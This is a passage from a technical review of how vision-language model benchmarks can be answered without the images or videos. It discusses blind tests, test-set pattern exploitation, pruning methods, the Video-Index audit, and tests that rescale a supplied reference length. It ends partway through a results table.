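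They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses cues in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they acknowledge that this is an inference. The instruction to guess also required the model to write down its reasons, which alone could have changed the answers. In either case, a blind test in which the model is told the image is missing can underestimate how well it scores without the image. QuantiPhy's test avoids this problem because the prompt stayed the same.

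Some of those cues are specific to the benchmark. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. A blind score therefore reflects both knowledge of typical values and patterns learned from a test set.

#### B-Clean

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for removing the questions that models can answer blind:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
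2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three benchmarks without the optional step. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
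|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, but not all of them were faulty. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, and B-Clean would remove those too. The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret because the models got every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that repeated its blind answers would score zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images.

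Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models included. The samples are small even for that purpose. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed order on two benchmarks, but their gap after cleaning is about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

Applying B-Clean to a numerical benchmark would also be difficult because someone has to decide how close a blind answer must be to count as correct. At a tolerance of 30%, the guess of 1.8 m would count as correct and B-Clean would remove the question about the yellow car's width, but at 25% the question would stay. The remaining questions would mostly be about objects with unusual dimensions, for which measuring and recalling typical sizes give different answers.

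*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may answer questions without the image in two ways. They may use the text alone, or they may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. If so, cleaning a benchmark of textual hints would address only the first. The researchers could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer with the image resembled its answer without it, and the prediction worked best on a radiology benchmark whose questions contain few textual hints. The paper presents the distinction between the two processes as a hypothesis and does not test it causally.

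### When the evidence contradicts the expectation

A blind test shows what a model can do without evidence, but it can't show what the model does when evidence conflicts with what it has learned.

In one case that Li and colleagues examined by hand, a simulated basketball moves on an ordinary-looking indoor court. They had set its acceleration to vary around 1 m/s², far below normal gravity, and the question included the ball's diameter, 0.282 m. When asked for the acceleration at 0.5 s, ChatGPT-5.1 answered 9.8, but the true value was 1.183 m/s². When asked for the speed at 1.5 s, it answered 14.7 m/s, which is 9.8 × 1.5, but the true value was 1.033 m/s. Both answers scored zero.

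The model showed no reasoning for either answer, but both almost certainly came from typical values. Even a rough look at the video would have ruled them out. A ball that falls from rest at 9.8 m/s² covers 11 m in 1.5 s, or 39 times its diameter. At 1 m/s², it covers about four diameters. The researchers selected this run, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested the same conflict on a larger scale, using multiple-choice questions instead of measurements. Their benchmark, InPhyRe, gives a model the first frame of a simulated scene and a description of a collision, and the model has to choose what happens to an object's motion. Some scenes follow normal physics, but in others a moving object hits a resting one of equal mass and carries on at full speed, or red objects pass through everything else. Since no model could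 predict these changes, the researchers first showed a few example videos from the same altered world, with questions and correct answers.

GPT-4.1 Mini chose correctly in 74% of ordinary collisions, but in only 5% of those where the moving object keeps its speed. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model consistently chose the familiar outcome despite the examples. Gemini 2 Flash fell from 92% to 71% on the same scenes, and to 11% when only red objects could pass through others.

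Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that the five proprietary models failed in every altered world except the one where objects start to spin after a head-on collision. Their figures are more mixed, with Gemini 2 Flash scoring 98% in a world where objects speed up along a wall after hitting it, about as well as it did under normal physics. All five were small, fast models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the best current ones.

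Good scores in an altered world can also mislead. Several open-weight models scored higher on the impossible spinning than on ordinary collisions. The researchers found that their errors about how objects rotate happened to match the altered rule. When models did follow an altered rule, they mostly took it from the written answers in the examples. Replacing the example videos with frames from unrelated ones changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in 87% of model-scene combinations.

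One set of scenes obeyed normal physics but went against the common association between size and weight. A large, light object bounced off a small, much heavier one, and the question stated which was heavier. Most models still did markedly worse than when the larger object was also the heavier one, because they relied on the prior that big things are heavy even though the text contradicted it.

### When relying on typical values is reasonable

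None of this means that a good estimator should ignore what it knows. If a photograph contains no reference, knowledge of typical sizes is the best evidence available, and people use it too. Statistics also gives a rule for combining it with a measurement. Suppose m is the measured value, with an error of σₘ on a logarithmic scale, and p is the typical value, around which such objects vary by σₚ. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

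log ŷ = w·log m + (1 − w)·log p, with w = σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₘ²)

The weight w on the measurement grows as the measurement gets more precise. Suppose car widths vary by 10%. In a photograph without a reference, where the scale may be off by a factor of two, w is about 0.02, and recalling a typical width is almost the best one can do. With a supplied length and a clear video, the measurement might be accurate to 5%, which raises w to 0.8. A car's speed varies far more than its width, so w is about 0.98 even if the measurement is only accurate to 10%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why recalling typical values can be sensible for Metric VQA and wrong for QuantiPhy.

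For the yellow car, giving the measurement a weight of 0.8 would combine the measured 2.44 m with the typical 1.8 m into 2.30 m. That is worse than the measurement alone, because this car is unusually wide. Over many ordinary cars, the combined estimate would have the smaller average error. It is therefore reasonable for a model to lean slightly on typical values, and doing so will improve its score on a benchmark of ordinary objects.

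A model's reliance on typical values becomes a measurement fault when it stays high despite good evidence. Tan and colleagues found patterns that suggest this happens. Models followed the supplied scale less closely in ordinary internet footage, and most also did so when asked for an object's size from a speed or an acceleration. Tan and colleagues suspect that models rely more on learned magnitudes when an object is familiar and easy to recognize. Familiarity justifies trusting the typical value somewhat more, but it doesn't make the supplied reference any less exact.

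The basketball example shows a second kind of fault. Gravity on Earth hardly varies, so the formula would give the typical value of 9.8 m/s² nearly all the weight, whatever the video showed. But that weighting is appropriate only if the ball is an ordinary case, and the video may be in slow motion or, as here, a simulation. If the model could measure the acceleration to within 20%, a value eight times smaller than expected would lie about ten standard errors away. An exception would then be far more plausible than a measurement error, so the model should drop the expected value instead of averaging it with the measurement.

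A system can also use typical sizes openly. *SceneRuler*, a 2026 method for measuring quantities in video, builds an explicit description of the scene and takes real-world magnitudes only from declared sources: the supplied reference, conventions, typical sizes for a class of object, and the fit to the video. A user can then tell whether a car's width of 1.8 m came from the pixels or from typical car sizes, which is impossible to tell from an ordinary model's number alone.

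## Answering from regularities in the test set

Some shortcuts work on only one benchmark because they depend on how its designers chose the questions, unlike the usual width of a car, which a model can use on any benchmark. If half the answers to one type of question are the same number, a model that has learned this can give that number without using the video or any information about the objects in it.

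*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones. A model that answers "How tall is the refrigerator?" from memorized appliance sizes is using a knowledge-based shortcut. One of the paper's statistical examples comes from CV-Bench, an image benchmark that asks, among other things, which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one. Designers can correct such an imbalance by choosing different questions. They can't remove a model's knowledge of refrigerators, but they can make it less useful by choosing refrigerators of unusual sizes.

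### Patterns in VSI-Bench's answers

VSI-Bench, the indoor video benchmark that QuantiPhy's metric comes from, has questions about counts, distances and sizes. *ReVSI* (2026), which presents a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that "2" is the correct answer to 53% of the original counting questions. VSI-Bench's designers had left out objects that appear only once, because counting them seemed trivial, so the smallest possible answer was 2.

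Always answering 2 to the counting questions on VSI-Bench scores 62. Nine of those points come from partial credit. For example, if the true count is 3, an answer of 2 is off by a third, which is within four of the benchmark's ten tolerances. The frequency baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer to a type of question. The table compares it with the scores of two models that saw the videos.

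| Question type | Baseline, original | Gemini 3 Pro, original | Qwen3-VL-8B, original | Baseline, rebuilt | Gemini 3 Pro, rebuilt | Qwen3-VL-8B, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 62.1 | 45.3 | 70.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 | 40.4 |
| Distance | 32.0 | 38.3 | 50.5 | 40.1 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 17.4 | 79.3 | 69.0 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 47.4 | 63.3 | 20.9 | 51.9 | 45.1 |

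On the original counting questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 17 points below a baseline that always answers 2, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored far higher than Gemini. ReVSI, the rebuilt version, makes the answers more varied by adding objects that appear once and questions that add up two categories. On ReVSI, Gemini leads by 20 points, and Qwen3-VL-8B falls below the baseline. ReVSI also corrects many wrong labels, so the more varied answers may not explain the whole reversal.

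Rebalancing a test set doesn't always lower the score a model can get by guessing. The team added longer distances and removed those under one metre, because two objects that close together are often visible in a single frame. The baseline for distance rose from 32.0 to 40.1, probably because the remaining distances differ less in relative terms.

The frequency baseline can also greatly underestimate what a guesser could score. For object size, it uses the same answer for dishwashers, kettles and beds. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest on these questions, giving it only the object's category and statistics on that category's sizes from other questions. It scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for the baseline and 64.6 for GPT-5.2, which was given the video.

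A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the training questions into smaller groups, for example by whether a category's typical size exceeds a metre, using the divisions that make the answers within each group most alike. A feature's Gini importance is the share of the total increase in similarity that comes from divisions on that feature, so the importances of all features add up to 1. The category's mean log size, the average of the logarithms of its objects' sizes, had an importance of 0.968, and the other five features together had less than 0.04. The forest therefore used almost nothing but category, though this doesn't mean that category explains 97% of the variation in size. Brown and colleagues also point out that the importances explain the forest's predictions, not how a vision-language model reaches its answers.

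The shortcut works better for objects that vary less in size. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, while radiators average 146.3 cm with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm. By the constant-guess calculation above, one fixed answer would score about 98 for the dishwashers and 32 for the radiators.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

A score of 61.4 doesn't show whether a language model would have to learn these sizes from the benchmark, since it may already know how big a dishwasher is. An ordinary blind test, like the one on QuantiPhy, shows what a model can already answer without the video, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's questions.

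Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to separate the two. They published it in November 2025 and later revised the paper; the figures here are from the revision. The test works as follows:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the text of the questions and answer options.
2. Split the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
3. Train a text-only language model on the questions and correct answers in four of the folds. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA.
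4. Score the trained model on the fifth fold. For multiple choice, the score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the MRA of its answer.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds held out, starting from the original model every time. Every question x then has a bias score s(x) from a model that never trained on it.
6. Subtract the zero-shot score s₀(x), which the original model got on the same question before any of this training.

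gain on one question: Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)
gain on the benchmark: average of s(x) − average of s₀(x)

Suppose the original model predicts that a dishwasher is 60 cm long and, after training on other dishwashers in the training folds, predicts 90 cm. The question then has a high bias score and a large gain. If the model had predicted 90 cm from the start, the bias score would still be high but the gain would be zero. A designer should therefore rank by s(x) to find every question that needs no video, and by Δs(x) to find patterns in the test set.

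| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

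The gain was largest on VSI-Bench's numerical questions, where the score nearly doubled even though the model received no video frames. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with large gains, both generate their questions from templates. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of questions, but many of those questions are similar, so a model can learn the usual answer.

MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, shows the opposite pattern. Training on other questions made little difference to Qwen2-7B, changing its score by −0.7, although the change is +5.4 if scoring counts only whether the model's top choice is correct. The larger GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge acquired before the test.

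MMStar is an image benchmark whose designers removed questions that language models could answer without the image. In zero-shot blind tests, Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. After training, its gain on VSI-Bench is two and a half times its gain on MMStar, so the similar zero-shot scores don't show that the two benchmarks are equally resistant to guessing.

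Subtracting the zero-shot score doesn't perfectly separate old knowledge from new, because training can also teach a model how to format an answer. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter, and these replies received the credit expected by chance. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4. Brown and colleagues report the smaller figure to avoid counting format learning as shortcut learning. A small gain also doesn't prove that a benchmark has no patterns, since a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

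Brown and colleagues did not test a benchmark that supplies a real-world reference in the question. On such a benchmark, a text-only model could learn the usual ratio of a car's width to its length from other questions and multiply the supplied length by it. It would get a high bias score even though it used the supplied length, so the stress test would show that the question doesn't require the video, but not whether a model neglects the scale. QuantiPhy also has about six questions per video, so all the questions about a video would have to be in the same fold.

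### Training on questions from the same templates

Models under evaluation normally don't train on the test answers, so an ordinary model without video wouldn't be expected to score 42.7. But training data produced the same way as a benchmark can contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using scenes from the training portions of the same datasets. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open-weight model, on these questions, then tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the video.

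| | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The vision-blind gap is the score with the video minus the score without it. After fine-tuning, the model scored eight points higher without the video than it had originally scored with it.

The gap grew by only 1.6 points, which is little evidence that the model got better at measuring. But as with QuantiPhy's blind scores, these figures don't show that shortcuts caused 18.8 of the 20.4 points.

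A test with different answer patterns gives more information. *ReVSI* compares several models fine-tuned for spatial questions with the models they started from. VST-7B-SFT's average score was 32.6 points higher than its base model's on VSI-Bench and 13.8 points higher on the rebuilt version. On counting questions, fine-tuning raised the score from 36.8 to 72.0 on the original version but lowered it from 36.9 to 35.4 on the rebuilt one, so what the model learned about counting helped only on the original.

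However, the paper understates the benefits of fine-tuning. For distances, all five fine-tuned models that it compares with a starting model improved more on the rebuilt questions than on the original ones. VST-7B-SFT gained 37.6 points on the rebuilt questions and 26.8 on the originals. The higher baseline for distance may explain part of that, but it rose by only eight points. The models seem to have learned something transferable about distance. Three of the five also improved at counting on the rebuilt questions, but only about half as much as on the original ones.

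ReVSI also removed every frame showing the object to be counted, which made the correct answer 0. People answered all 997 questions correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 74.0% correctly, and none of the six fine-tuned models exceeded 8.1%. Even with a black video, five of those six answered 0 less than 1% of the time. VSI-Bench has no questions about absent objects, and most of the fine-tuned models were trained on data made in much the same way, so they may have learned that the answer is never 0.

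Using a black video makes this test too easy. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 0 for 99.8% of the black videos but for only 34.7% of the videos that still showed the rest of the room. The paper nevertheless describes Qwen3-VL as correctly answering 0 when the objects are absent. On questions about object size, Qwen scored 65.3 with the real videos and 0.7 with black ones, while InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0 and 50.3. InternVL evidently gives typical sizes even when it can see nothing. Qwen's low score shows only that it responds differently to a black screen, so it isn't evidence that Qwen measures the objects it can see.

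### Pruning the questions

Once designers know which questions a text-only model can answer, they can rewrite them, choose more varied objects or remove the questions. Brown and colleagues propose a procedure for removal called Iterative Bias Pruning:

1. Calculate a bias score for every question.
2. Remove a batch of questions with the highest scores.
3. Calculate new scores for the remaining questions.
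4. Repeat until the procedure has removed a set number of questions, or until no remaining score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The scores need recalculating because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are. If a benchmark loses most of its typically sized dishwashers, for example, the average size of the remaining ones may be a poor guide to the size of any one of them.

Brown and colleagues created the pruned benchmark they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by writing separate filters by hand for each type of question instead of using this procedure. The filters were based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The table shows the scores of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

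| | Original | Debiased | Random removal of 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 | |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 | |
| Vision-blind gap | 12.4 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

A smaller test could have a different gap by luck, so the necessary comparison is with removing questions at random. Over ten random draws, the gap averaged 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which means the widening to 16.7 comes from the choice of questions.

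The filters removed questions that were easy to guess, so the fall in the blind score, which Brown and colleagues treat as the main result, was almost guaranteed. The score with video fell less, which is stronger evidence that the remaining questions depend more on the video. Even so, the fine-tuned model kept 66% of its score without the video, down from 78% on the original set.

The effect also varied between models. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model specialized in spatial reasoning, and by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. These two already had the highest blind scores. For five other models, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2. This is plausible if those models had not learned the benchmark's patterns, since removing the patterns would then have little effect on their scores.

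The automatic procedure worked less well than the hand-written filters. When it ranked questions separately within each type and removed 54% of them, the gap reached 14.1 to 14.7. When it ranked all numerical questions together and all multiple-choice questions together, and removed 19.5% in total, the gap stayed at 12.4. On MMMU, where the stress test had found few patterns, removing 100 questions moved another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the 4.6 to 8.8 range that random removals produced.

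#### Problems that pruning leaves

One question about a scene can reveal the answer to another, as when a question that lists a room's objects in order of appearance helps with a second question about that order. Random folds put such questions on both sides of the split, so part of the measured score may come from shared scenes. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene within one fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0, so shared scenes explain little of the main result.

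Pruning can also create new patterns. A filter that removes objects close to their category's average size leaves mostly unusually large or small ones, and a model could learn to avoid average sizes in its answers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased. The benchmark's lower blind score comes from models trained on the old patterns, and a model trained on questions filtered in the same way might score higher.

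The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium and 212 easy. A model's overall scores on the original and pruned sets therefore average over different mixes of questions. Brown and colleagues release the pruned set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

Finally, which questions are removed depends heavily on the model used to find patterns. When the language model and the random forest each selected 200 questions for removal, only about 19 were on both lists. Part of the disagreement may arise because the language model ranked questions by its gain and the forest ranked them by s(x). Designers who remove every question one model finds may still leave many that another could answer from patterns.

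### Video-Index

Brown and colleagues applied their test to five benchmarks. In October 2026, Song, Xu and colleagues audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks in *Video-Index*, taking up to 300 questions from each. They used a series of shortcut attacks that they call the attack pyramid. Each level gives the attacking programs more information, but never the intact video.

An attack succeeds if it gets almost the same accuracy as a model that watches the video properly. For that reference, Song and colleagues mainly used Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. They define a benchmark's exploitability at a level as the best accuracy any attacker has reached up to that level, minus the accuracy expected by chance:

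exploitability = best attacker's accuracy − chance
the benchmark breaks if exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance − 5 points

Chance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a benchmark counts as broken once an attacker scores within five points of the reference. The table shows the level at which each benchmark first broke. The last column covers the 20 benchmarks that mainly test spatial and physical understanding.

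| Level | What the attackers get | All 115 | Spatial and physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Answer options without the question | 17 | 4 |
| Text | Question and options | 13 | 1 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmark and their answers | 5 | 2 |
| Frame | One frame, or separate captions of 32 frames | 27 | 2 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 | 4 |
| Unbroken | | 38 | 7 |

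On 35 benchmarks, attackers given no frames came close to the reference. The pool level follows Brown and colleagues' idea of learning from other test questions. One attacker copies the answer to the most similar earlier question, another gives a language model the eight most similar questions with their answers, and a third trains a simple statistical model to predict the answer letter. Repetition makes this easier, and in 63 benchmarks at least half the questions are near-duplicates of others.

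STI-Bench, a test of spatial and temporal understanding, illustrates both problems. Accuracy was 47.2% without the video and 48.8% with 32 frames. In a larger run on all 4,128 questions, a simple rule that used the answers to other questions about the same video scored 71 points above chance. An ordinary model doesn't have those answers, but the result shows how well the answers about one video predict each other. Accuracy on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions depends more on the video, rising from 39.0% without it to about 60% with 32 frames.

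#### How to read a broken benchmark

A benchmark can break because its answers are easy to guess or because the reference model is poor at it. Suppose random guessing scores 25% and the reference model scores 28% with the video. Random guessing is within five points of the reference, so the benchmark breaks at the first level even if its options contain no clues to the answer. Song and colleagues note that option-level breaks are especially common where the reference scores close to chance.

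The number of benchmarks that remain unbroken also depends heavily on the five-point tolerance. It is 45 with a tolerance of three points and 19 with a tolerance of eight. The number that break before any visual input varies less, from 33 to 49.

Some attacks are also irrelevant to what a benchmark is meant to test. Shuffling the frames shouldn't affect a question about the size of a room, so a good score on shuffled frames doesn't reveal a flaw in the benchmark. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the count, applying the order attacks only to benchmarks about time and dropping the text attacks for those about reasoning and knowledge. The number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 53, including 11 of the 20 spatial and physical benchmarks.

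Song and colleagues also report that newer benchmarks break earlier. Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before any visual input, against 19% of older ones. The difference could be chance, because only 26 of the benchmarks are from 2024 or earlier. They suggest that designers increasingly use language models to write questions and options, which can leave clues in the wording, but they did not test this directly.

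#### The 840 remaining questions

Song and colleagues then built a new test, also called Video-Index, from a pool of 505,518 questions. Two small Qwen models tried to answer the multiple-choice questions from the text, the options, a single frame, or 32 frames in correct or random order. The researchers removed the questions the models got right, which eliminated 76% of the distinct questions. From the rest, they selected 840 that were especially hard for the two models and had Claude Opus 5 check the answers against the video.

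| System | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with tools for inspecting the video | 79.3 | 18.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the same tools | 70.6 | 24.9 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 with a fixed set of frames | 56.8 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open-weight model tested | 19.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |

GPT-6 Astra's gap of 60.6 points is strong evidence that it uses the videos to answer these questions. On the 210 spatial and physical questions, it scored 80.4 and the volunteers scored 56.0.

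The low scores of the open-weight models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.4% without the video, far below chance, because it was used to help filter out the questions it could answer that way. Other small models probably make similar mistakes, so the filtering lowers their scores too. The cleaned benchmarks in *Mirage* have the same problem.

All of these attacks remove or reorder information given to the model. None changes a quantity stated in the question, and the audit excludes open numerical answers. A model could therefore depend on the video for every answer, show a wide vision-blind gap, and still give the same width for a car whether the question says it is 5.67 m or 56.7 m long.

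## Multiplying the supplied reference and watching the answer

To test whether models use the reference length in the question, Li and colleagues changed it and kept the video the same. They used the same 161 2D QuantiPhy questions as in their test without video, and multiplied the reference in each by each of ten factors α: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 700. The correct answer changes by the same factor, so a model that measures the objects on the screen and converts those measurements using the number in the question should score about as well as before.

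All 21 models scored lower. The table shows the MRA of ten of them, with the second column averaged over the ten factors.

| Model | True reference | Altered reference | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 29.9 | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 34.0 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 14.4 | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 31.6 | 33% |
| InternVL-3.5-30B | 45.4 | 12.1 | 73% |
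| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 12.0 | 70% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 40.0 | 9.2 | 77% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 11.6 | 54% |

In the full table on Li and colleagues' project website, the median loss in score across the 21 models is 51%. Only five models lost more than 70%, none lost 80%, and Qwen3-VL-32B kept two thirds of its score. The table therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that most models' scores dropped by 80%. They also write that even the strongest model's score dropped by 70%, which fits ChatGPT-5.1, the leader on the full benchmark, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score on these questions.

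They also write that the answers stayed close to the original magnitudes, but the scores are too high for that. Suppose a model gave the right answer at the nominal scale and repeated it whatever the reference. At α = 5, its answer would be a fifth of the correct one, an error of 80%, which scores 0.1 under the looser set of tolerances. It would score nothing at the other nine factors, so its average would be 1 out of 100. A less accurate model would do slightly better, because some of its wrong answers would happen to fit the altered reference. By the log-normal calculation used earlier for constant guesses, a model with a nominal score of 37.5 would average about 3. Every model with a nominal score above 37.5 got at least 9.2 in the altered test, so the supplied number must have changed many of their answers, though often not by enough.

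The competition website, QuantiPhy Challenge (2026), describes the top model as collapsing entirely under altered references. ChatGPT-5.1 did lose most of its score, but an average of 15.4 could come from following the reference fully on a few questions or partly on many. To tell which happened, we need to see how much the individual answers changed.

### Why the correct answer changes by exactly α

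Tan and colleagues built their test on the rule that enlarging a whole scene leaves the video unchanged. In the simple camera model, a point at sideways position X and distance Z appears f·X/Z pixels to the side of the centre. If everything becomes α times larger, including the distance from the camera, that offset becomes

f·αX/αZ = f·X/Z

The α cancels, and it does so at every moment of the clip. Sizes, speeds and accelerations all grow by α, because each contains one factor of length and the frame rate fixes the time. In the formula y = ρR, the ratio R comes from the video and stays the same, so

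y(αρ) = αρ × R = α × y(ρ)

Mathematicians call a function with this property homogeneous, and machine learning researchers call a model equivariant if its outputs change with its inputs in this way. The relation is exact, and you can check it without knowing the correct answer. If a model outputs 38.4 cm/s for a ball's speed, it should output 768 cm/s when the reference is twenty times larger, whether or not 38.4 was right.

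The enlarged scene doesn't have to be possible on Earth. A ball that falls from rest covers 11 m in 1.5 s. At α = 10, it covers 110 m in the same time, which requires a gravity of 98 m/s². If the original question supplies gravity as the reference, the altered question must therefore give it as 98 m/s². If the reader is instead expected to know that gravity is 9.8 m/s², the relation no longer applies, because that constant and the video together already fix the scale. Tan and colleagues exclude such questions, along with those whose answers are durations or ratios, which don't change with α.

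### Response slope and equivariance error

Tan and colleagues asked each question at seven scales, with α at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 100. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the answers ŷ:

log ŷ(α) = log c + s × log α, or equivalently ŷ(α) = c × α^s

The response slope s is 1 if the answer grows in proportion to the reference and 0 if the answer does not change. The constant c is the fitted answer at the nominal scale, and a model can have a slope of 1 with a badly wrong c. Tan and colleagues therefore report both accuracy and the slope.

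Suppose a model answers a question correctly at the nominal scale and has a slope of 0.7. Changing the reference by a factor of 10 then changes its answer by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. The table shows this model at the other six scales, using the looser set of tolerances.

| α | Correct answer changes by | Model's answer changes by | Model's answer ÷ correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
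| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

At α = 100, the model's answer is a quarter of the correct one and scores 0.2. At α = 0.01, it is four times the correct one and scores 0. Both answers are off by a factor of four, but MRA penalizes overestimates more, so a test's choice of α values affects its average score. Six of QuantiPhy's ten values are above 1, where the scoring is more lenient. The slope weights errors in both directions equally.

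A model's answers could grow in proportion to α on average while scattering widely around that trend, and the slope shows little of this scatter. The equivariance error includes it by measuring how far the answer at each altered scale lies from α times the answer at the nominal scale. The error is in powers of ten, or dex, so 0.3 dex is a factor of two. On QuantiPhy, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a median slope of 0.33 and an error of 0.72 dex, a factor of about five. Tan and colleagues tested that model over a narrower range, from α = 0.05 to 20. On that range, a smooth response with a slope of 0.33 would by itself produce an error of about 0.67 dex, so most of the error came from the model responding too weakly to the reference, and little from scatter.

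The fit leaves out replies that contain no positive number, so a model that refuses to answer when the reference is absurd will lose accuracy without lowering its slope.

### Rescaling the camera distances

Of the 159 QuantiPhy questions that Tan and colleagues used, 90 give a real-world distance from the camera as well as the reference. Enlarging the scene increases that distance too, so both values have to be multiplied in the altered question.

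For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median slope on these 90 questions was 0.14 when only the reference was multiplied and 0.76 when everything was. The straight line also fitted much worse when only the reference changed, with a median R² of 0.46 against 0.90. MRA averaged over the seven scales was also lower, at 16.9 against 25.9.

Tan and colleagues call the reference-only version inconsistent. A ball ten times wider but still 13.8 m from the camera should span ten times as many pixels, but in the video it doesn't. Only a lens with a much wider field of view could explain the image. A model that used the stated distance and assumed an ordinary lens could reasonably leave its answer almost unchanged, and the test would wrongly count that as ignoring the scale. QuantiPhy's own altered-reference test avoids this problem because its 2D questions don't give camera distances.

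Changing the reference alone hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to these questions, but changing the distances as well affected them a lot. The model may therefore rely mostly on the distances, which it could do by combining them with a typical field of view. Altering only the distances would test this. If the model does rely mostly on them, a high slope on a 3D question shows that its answers depend on some of the supplied lengths, but not that they depend on the reference.

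### What eight models did

Tan and colleagues ran the consistent version on eight models in August 2026. The last column is the average of the scores at the six scales other than 1, calculated from their full results.

| Model | Median slope | Questions with slope below 0.5 | MRA at α = 0.3 | MRA at α = 1 | MRA at α = 3 | Average MRA, α ≠ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
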